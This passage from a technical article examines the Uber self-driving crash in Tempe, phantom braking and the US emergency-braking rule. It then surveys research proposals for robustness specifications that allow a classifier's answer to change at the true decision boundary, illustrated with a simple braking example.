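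Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system also waited until late but then braked hard, so engineers can limit false alarms without weakening the eventual response.

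Earlier recognition would have mattered most, because the failure to predict Herzberg's path delayed braking by more than three seconds, compared with one second for the suppression. Uber ran a simulation with software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before that time and avoided her without an emergency stop.

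### The probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

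The board also listed contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. The board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transportation department exercised too little oversight of automated vehicle testing.

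The board did not include action suppression in its statement of probable cause. It accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to Uber relying on the suppression while also preventing the system from braking hard to lessen an impact and removing other protections. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and, about five months before the crash, had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

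Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had phased out action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber also put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that detected when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department.

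Uber reported that removing the suppression caused no increase in false alarms or in hard braking for nonexistent hazards. This suggests that the suppression had been unnecessary, but the new tests were much easier. Uber confined them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, while the car in Tempe had been allowed to go 45 mph. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so fewer situations call for hard braking.

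### The harm from braking for nothing

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because real emergencies are rare. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, a total of 560,000 miles. If the software had wrongly detected one emergency every 1,000 miles, cars that always braked immediately would have made 560 needless emergency stops on that route. Each stop could have injured someone in the car or caused a rear-end collision.

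Rear-end crashes were already the most common kind for Uber's test cars. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figure of 25 does not separate crashes that followed needless braking from those in which the other driver was inattentive.

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking have the same problem, which drivers call phantom braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has investigated complaints about it. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, one investigation covered about 400,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after owners reported sudden braking when nothing was in the way. Drivers have made similar complaints about 2017 to 2019 Honda Accords and CR-Vs and 2019 and 2020 Mazda3s.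 The complaints show that needless braking is a real problem, but the number of vehicles under investigation does not measure how many people it has injured.

### The US rule on emergency braking

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new passenger cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. The Tempe crash happened in darkness and within that speed range. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

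The rule also tests for needless braking. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes during roadwork, and in another it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. These two tests don't cover everything that could cause a false alarm, such as shadows or overhead signs. But the rule requires braking in some tests and limits it in others, so a manufacturer cannot pass by making the system insensitive to everything.

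Carmakers argue that the rule requires too much braking. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says the new systems would cause more rear-end collisions, and its president predicted that the systems would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". In January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The next month, the court put the case on hold while the government reconsidered. The case was still on hold in April 2026, when Harris and her co-authors described it.

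On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explained that 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. It also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it does not yet have a firm estimate of that harm to weigh against the 360 lives. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The 2029 deadline still applies unless the agency adopts the change.

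## Can the requirement be rewritten to respect the boundary?

The US braking rule tests for both missed and needless braking. Local robustness penalizes only changes in the answer, so "never brake" scores well in the example with the narrow braking band. Researchers have proposed several ways to rewrite the requirement so that the answer may, or even must, change at the true boundary. Each needs some information about where that boundary lies.

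### Judging an altered input by its own label

The most direct repair is to compare the model's answer on an altered input with the correct answer for that altered input. Let f be the model and g the rule that gives the true label. Robust accuracy counts a failure at x if f(x′) differs from g(x) for some x′ within the radius. Diochnos and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, instead count a failure if

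f(x′) ≠ g(x′) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The table applies both definitions to the braking example, where braking is correct from 0 to 0.1 and the radius is 0.1.

| Rule | Score using the original label | Score using the altered input's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 85% | 100% |
| Never brake | 95% | 85% |
| Brake from −0.1 to 0.2 | 80% | 75% |

The correct rule now scores 100% at any radius. "Never brake" fails for every input within 0.1 of the band, because changing the input by 0.1 or less can make braking correct.

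*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) counts an alteration as adversarial only if the model was right on the original input, the true label stays the same and the model's answer becomes wrong. This narrower definition doesn't penalize a model for correctly changing its answer, but it also doesn't penalize a model for keeping its answer after the true label has changed. Only the ordinary error count can detect that mistake.

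Suggala and colleagues prove that their definition removes the tradeoff. If g is the most accurate classifier possible, g has the lowest clean error and no adversarial error, so it minimizes

clean error + λ · adversarial error

for any weight λ. Every other classifier that minimizes the sum is equally accurate. With the usual definition, a large enough λ favors less accurate classifiers whenever the true boundary runs too close to the data. In an artificial test, they placed two classes on either side of a gap 2 units wide and made 30% of the labels wrong at random. At radii up to 1, half the gap, robust training still reached the lowest possible error of 30%. At larger radii the error could rise.

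Even under the new definition, an accurate classifier may not be robust. Suggala and colleagues construct classifiers whose clean error is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible, but which an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs without changing the true label. Training therefore still requires searching for alterations and deciding which of them preserve the label. People are the natural judges for images, but they cannot label every picture that adversarial training generates. Suggala and colleagues suggest using a well-trained "teacher" network instead. If the teacher is wrong, a large λ pulls the new model toward the same mistakes.

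### Matching probabilities instead of labels

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, apply a similar repair to probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the labels for input x, and q(x) the model's. Ordinary adversarial training compares q(x′) with p(x), so even a model that reproduces the true probabilities exactly does not generally have the lowest robust error. Pang and colleagues propose the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which is the average over x of

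max D(p(x′), q(x′)) over all x′ within the radius,

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The error is zero when the model matches the true probabilities everywhere.

Nobody knows p(x′) for an altered photograph, and Pang and colleagues found that estimates from their initial experiments varied too much to use. They therefore bound SCORE using the ordinary robust error, R. If D is a proper distance, the triangle inequality gives

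|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Lowering R at first lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once R falls below C, however, lowering it further raises the lower limit, because the model has become smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when R reached roughly that value. For photographs, C is unknown.

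In practice, Pang and colleagues replaced the usual loss with a squared difference that still uses the original label. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, the table compares their networks with those from an earlier method that used the same architecture and a million generated images.

| Images | Clean accuracy, earlier method | Clean accuracy, new loss | Robust accuracy, earlier method | Robust accuracy, new loss |
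|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 88.6% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.2% | 63.7% | 30.8% | 31.1% |

These results use a TRADES penalty weight β of 3. With β at 6, the new loss reached only 86.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the gain depended on a weaker penalty. The tests also assume that the true label never changes within the radius. The results show that less smoothing can improve accuracy, but not that the model changes its answer where the true label changes.

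Judging an altered input by its own label makes sense if the alteration changes the scene or what a picture shows, but it is wrong if only the measurement changes. A car at 0.05 whose sensor reads 0.12 should brake, even though a car actually at 0.12 should continue. Diochnos and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which the model receives a corrupted input and has to recover the label of the original. Near the boundary, no rule can always do that, so an engineer has to decide which mistake is worse.

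### Checking violations against a stand-in for an expert

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often an apparent violation of local robustness is a reasonable answer. They ran a verifier on three MNIST networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03. When the verifier found an altered image that changed a network's answer, they checked the new answer against a vote among other networks, which stood in for a human expert. They accepted any label that about 30% of the networks chose, so an ambiguous image could have several acceptable labels.

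The new answer was acceptable in 190 of 3,320 cases on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%). The paper's headline figures, 6.9% and 1.95%, each cover only one network.

The researchers also checked one network's results on each dataset by eye. Their counts imply that 79 of 695 apparent violations on MNIST (11.4%) were reasonable answers, though the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. The vote had identified only 35 of the 79. On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 were reasonable, and the vote had identified 8 of them. Networks are therefore a poor substitute for people in judging which answers are reasonable, at least when the networks are as simple as most of these were.

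At such small radii, many of the false alarms probably come from pictures that were ambiguous before they were altered, such as a 4 that could be a 9. Afzal and colleagues therefore changed the requirement to allow any label that the vote accepted for the original image. On the MNIST network they had inspected, this cut the false alarms to 22 of 682, or 3.2%. But the number of images that the verifier could prove robust rose only from 294 to 307, because most of the violations at this radius were real mistakes, which the new requirement still rules out.

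*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposed a related requirement earlier. An expert lists groups of classes that the network may reasonably confuse, and the network's leading classes must stay the same throughout the ball and all belong to one group. The expert has to know which classes border each other, but not where the boundary runs.

### Varying the radius

Another fix keeps the original label but shrinks the ball until it no longer crosses the true boundary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, require a model to give the same answer throughout the largest ball around x in which the best possible classifier's answer doesn't change. On the braking line, the radius is 0.5 at −0.5, 0.05 in the middle of the band and zero at the boundary. The correct rule meets this requirement everywhere.

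They also show that a small change in the chosen radius can have a large effect. If a share s of inputs lies within the radius of the true boundary, the most robust classifier's clean error is at most s above the lowest possible. But a slightly larger radius can make the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs, as in the earlier example of strips with alternating labels.

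Since the best possible classifier is unknown, Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from training data as

c · ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training point with a different label. If c is at most one half, balls with different labels cannot overlap. Two such points a distance D apart each have a ρ of at most D, so their radii add up to at most D. For Izza and Marques-Silva's five training points, c = 1/2 gives:

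| Training point | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

A fixed radius could be no larger than 0.15, so the outer points gain protection without forcing an error at the inner ones.

For images, this estimate can make the original problem worse. With c = 1/2, every MNIST training image would get a radius of about 0.37 or more, although changes of 0.3 already altered what people saw in about a fifth of the digits. On CIFAR-10, the radii would be at least 0.106, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. The distance to the nearest training point with another label measures a gap in the data, and the true boundary may be much closer.

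Chowdhury and Urner prove that nearest-neighbor classification still approaches perfect accuracy when it uses these balls, provided each input has one definite label. But the number of examples their proof requires includes the factor 3^d · d^(d/2), where d is the number of features, and this factor is about 6 billion for only ten features. The method may need far fewer examples in practice, but the theorem offers little assurance for images.

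Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently proposed regions that grow with the distance from other classes. They aim for the most robust classifier among those with the highest possible accuracy. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) instead gives each training example the largest radius at which the current network is certifiably robust, up to a fixed cap. That radius depends on the network's boundary rather than the true one, so the method relaxes the requirement wherever the network is less robust, even if the true label is constant there.

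### Letting the model abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output, ⊥, that means "no answer". Their version of global robustness requires that

if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, then F(x₁) = F(x₂), or at least one of them is ⊥.

A classifier with several labels can satisfy this requirement by abstaining in a strip between each pair of classes. The network gives its leading class j only if

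y_j − y_i > (K_i + K_j) · r for every other class i,

where y is a class's score, K is an upper bound on that score's Lipschitz constant and r is the radius to certify. This is the guaranteed radius from the margin and the Lipschitz constant, applied every time the network runs. With r = ε/2, the network meets the global requirement at ε. If two inputs at most ε apart received different labels, the point halfway between them would need both.

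The table shows the cost in correct answers.

| Images | L2 radius r | Correct if the network always answers | Correct and certified | Correct answers replaced by ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3 points |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1 points |

On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 7.8 of those 18.6 points. For the other 10.8, the attacks failed but the Lipschitz bound could not prove the answer safe, so some of the abstentions may have been unnecessary.

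Abstaining does not by itself protect a narrow class. Leino and colleagues train the network as if abstaining were always wrong, which makes the target ordinary robust accuracy again. On the braking line at a radius of 0.1, "never brake" never abstains and scores 95%. The correct rule abstains from −0.1 to 0.2, which includes the whole braking band, and scores 85%. But it never makes a mistake, while "never brake" is wrong on 5% of inputs. The correct rule is therefore better if an abstention is less than a third as bad as an error. Reducing the radius to 0.02 also helps, because the correct rule then abstains on only 4% of inputs and brakes in the middle of the band.

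The model abstains near its own boundary, so it doesn't abstain when it is confidently wrong. *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a simpler version, in which a robust classifier abstains within a set distance of its boundary. Computing that distance is impractical for a neural network, so the method runs an attack on each new input to see how easily the label changes. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) points out that a classifier can be very hard to fool but useless if it answers "don't know" even to natural inputs.

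### Requiring constancy only where the model is confident

Athavale and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, let the label change near the model's boundary without an extra output. In essence, they require that

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the model's confidence at x is high, then x and x′ get the same label.

A violation is a pair of nearby inputs with different labels, where the network classifies at least one of the inputs with high confidence. A network can therefore have several classes and still satisfy the requirement everywhere, as long as its confidence is low near the boundaries between them.

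This guarantee depends on how confidence is defined. Suppose a two-class network computes its confidence from the margin m as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and "high" means at least 90%, which requires a margin of at least 2.2. Dividing all scores by a large enough number would leave every label unchanged but make the network confident nowhere. The network would then meet the requirement without giving any protection. The requirement is useful only if the network is often confident and its confidence matches how often it is right.

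Athavale and colleagues tested their verifier on four networks, proving some properties and finding counterexamples to others. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that this earlier verifier often produces spurious counterexamples because its approximation is coarse. Whenever the newer verifier, TwoSafe, proved a network safe but the earlier one reported a violation, the researchers inspected the violation and found it spurious. Better verification removes such false alarms, but it cannot show whether a network's confident answers are correct.

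### When the system must act at once

A system that reads medical scans can abstain by passing the scan to a doctor, but a car moving at 45 mph has to do something while it abstains, so the engineer has to choose a fallback action. Uber's one-second wait worked like an abstention with continued driving as the fallback, which was the dangerous action in Tempe.

Braking is usually a safer fallback, but not if the car behind is too close. If the car can't stop before an obstacle, neither left nor right is safe from every position, so no fixed direction works as a fallback. Hysteresis instead keeps the previous choice, provided it is still acceptable. Lamport's principle still applies to abstaining, because the controller has to use the same continuous input to decide whether to abstain.

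If braking is an acceptable fallback, abstaining gives a sensible rule in the narrow-band example. At a radius of 0.1, the correct rule abstains between −0.1 and 0.2, so a car that brakes whenever its controller abstains will brake throughout that range. A sensor error of up to 0.1 then cannot make the car miss a necessary stop.

### Stating the right answer for a region

A specification can state which outputs are acceptable throughout a region instead of comparing neighboring inputs. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. The original design looked up advisories in a very large table, which engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace.

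In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and his co-authors wrote ten properties for these networks and tested them with a verifier. One property covers an intruder straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft:

for every input x in R: N(x) ≠ "clear of conflict".

The region R includes distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and directions within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The two aircraft fly on nearly opposite headings, at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The verifier proved the property for all 42 networks tested.

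A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be perfectly smooth but would violate this property. The property also allows either a left or a right turn, so a network may switch abruptly between them when the intruder is straight ahead. Local robustness would forbid that switch, even though either turn may be safe.

People who understand the task must supply such a property, and they can state it only where they are sure of the correct behavior. At the speeds in this example, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, but the property does not determine how much earlier the warning should begin, which is a harder question. On the braking line, an engineer who knew each threshold to within 0.01 could require braking from 0.01 to 0.09 and continuing below −0.01 and above 0.11. A network that never brakes would fail this specification, but a network could either brake or continue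 in the uncertain strips around the thresholds.

### Finding regions for a satellite fault detector

ACAS Xu's regions are easy to describe because its inputs are physical quantities. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) tries to find similar regions for a less convenient input. The system it studies detects faults in reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite, using a histogram of sudden changes in friction. A network with one hidden layer of ten neurons detects whether the histogram shows anomaly C and, if so, assigns one of three urgency levels. A second small network does the same for anomaly D.

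The researchers first checked local robustness to disturbances that experts considered realistic, including noise, missing data and a drifting sensor. Changing the signal's amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the classification. The results improved when the researchers counted only whether the network noticed the anomaly and ignored the urgency level. These checks were approximate because they estimated the range of possible histograms from ten disturbed copies of each signal.

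The researchers then looked for constraints that guarantee a class. The histogram had to fit within an envelope, and the sum of its bars, each weighted by its position, had to lie within a set interval.

| Class | Interval for the weighted sum | Histograms of that class outside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No anomaly C | 0.51 to 1 | 1.3% |
| C, lowest urgency | 1.32 to 1.83 | 11% |
| C, middle urgency | none found | – |
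| C, highest urgency | 2.56 to 4.29 | 0% |

The class without the anomaly also needed limits on averages of neighboring bars. The verifier proved that every histogram meeting the constraints for one of these three classes gets the right label, including histograms absent from the data. The missing class lies between two others, as the braking band does. Longuet and colleagues also found no working constraints for any class of anomaly D.

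The constraints come from histograms that the algorithm had classified correctly. The regions therefore describe where this network is reliable more than how any network should behave, and inputs outside them have no guarantee.

### Using patterns inside the network

Nobody can describe every picture of a 1 by setting limits on its pixels. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, describe the region by the network's internal activity instead. In the networks they study, each neuron is either on or off for a given image. For each digit, they list the neurons that are on for at least 99% of its training images and those that are off for at least 99%. The specification for digit ℓ is

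for every input x that matches the pattern of ℓ: the score of ℓ is higher than every other score.

For the digit 1, a verifier proved this over the whole input space. The pattern matched 959 of 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Balls around training images cover test images much less well. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, the training image closest to a test image was 0.53 away in L∞ distance, but an adversarial example lay only 0.2 from that training image. Any ball around the training image large enough to include the test image would also include the adversarial example.

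The 84% applies only to the digit 1. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of test images matched their patterns, and Geng and colleagues did not report the same whole-space proof for them. On CIFAR-10, they took seven images for which a small alteration was already known to fool the network. Using stricter patterns, which fewer images match, and a radius ten times as large, they proved three of the seven safe against one wrong label each. Those guarantees cover only altered images that still match the pattern, so an attacker can escape them by changing the pattern.

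The training labels give some information about the true classes, but the trained network determines which images count as similar. If the network relies on a shortcut, the pattern may include it. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that matches a verified pattern for 1. They attribute such cases to ambiguous data, which may be right, but the proof cannot show whether the image is ambiguous or the network made a mistake.

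### Requiring the output to respond

None of these region specifications directly requires a model to react to a particular change. Johannes Welbl and his co-authors wrote a specification of that kind for text in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020). They worked on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models often stay confident after most of the words are gone. Their specification is

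P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from x,

where ŷ is the model's original answer. Deleting evidence should never make the model more confident in it.

With ordinary training, they could verify this for 2.8% of test examples from SNLI, a standard dataset for the task. Training that used bounds on the network's outputs raised the share to 18.4%, a large improvement that still left more than four fifths of the examples without a proof.

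Engineers can write this specification without knowing where the true boundary lies. They only have to assume that removing evidence should not make a model more confident. That assumption sometimes fails, since deleting a confusing aside can reasonably make a reader more certain. The specification is also weaker than a requirement that the answer change, because a model that ignored its input would have the same confidence before and after every deletion and would pass. Engineers therefore need to combine it with an accuracy test, or with pairs of inputs known to require different answers. On the braking line, requiring different outputs at −0.05 and 0.05 would be enough to exclude "never brake".

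### Giving the two errors different costs

When the alteration is a measurement error, the original label remains correct, and the useful repair is to change how much each mistake counts. Suppose a needless brake costs 1 and a missed brake costs c. As before, an input fails if any reading within 0.1 of it leads to the wrong action. For 100 evenly spread inputs, the costs are:

- **Never brake:** all 5 braking inputs fail, which costs 5c.
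- **Correct rule:** the 5 braking inputs fail, and so do the 10 "continue" inputs within 0.1 of the band, which costs 5c + 10.
- **Brake from −0.1 to 0.2:** no braking input fails, but the 20 "continue" inputs from −0.2 to 0 and from 0.1 to 0.3 do, which costs 20.

The wider rule beats "never brake" when 20 is less than 5c, which means c is greater than 4. If a missed brake has a weight of c = 20, the totals are 100 for "never brake", 110 for the correct rule and 20 for the wider one.

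Protecting only part of the band is never better than both of these options. To protect a stretch of width w, a rule must brake over a width of w + 0.2. For 100 inputs, the cost is then at least

50 · [(w + 0.3) + c · (0.1 − w)].

When c is greater than 1, this falls as w grows, so a rule that protects any of the band should protect all of it. The most robust rule therefore jumps from erasing the class to widening it as c passes 4. The correct rule is never the most robust one, because its loss is always 10 higher than that of "never brake".

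Even when the sensor is perfect, the wider rule brakes needlessly on 10% of inputs. An engineer also has to know where the band is before widening it, and has to estimate c.

The threshold of 4 assumes the worst possible error on every reading. If each error is instead random and evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1, a car should brake when c times the probability that it is in the band exceeds the probability that it is not. When c is only slightly above 1, the best rule brakes for readings from about 0 to 0.1, just like the correct rule. At c = 4 it brakes from −0.06 to 0.16, and at c = 20 from about −0.09 to 0.19. The braking range widens gradually as missed brakes become worse relative to needless ones, and it still includes some readings unless a missed brake is less bad than a needless one.
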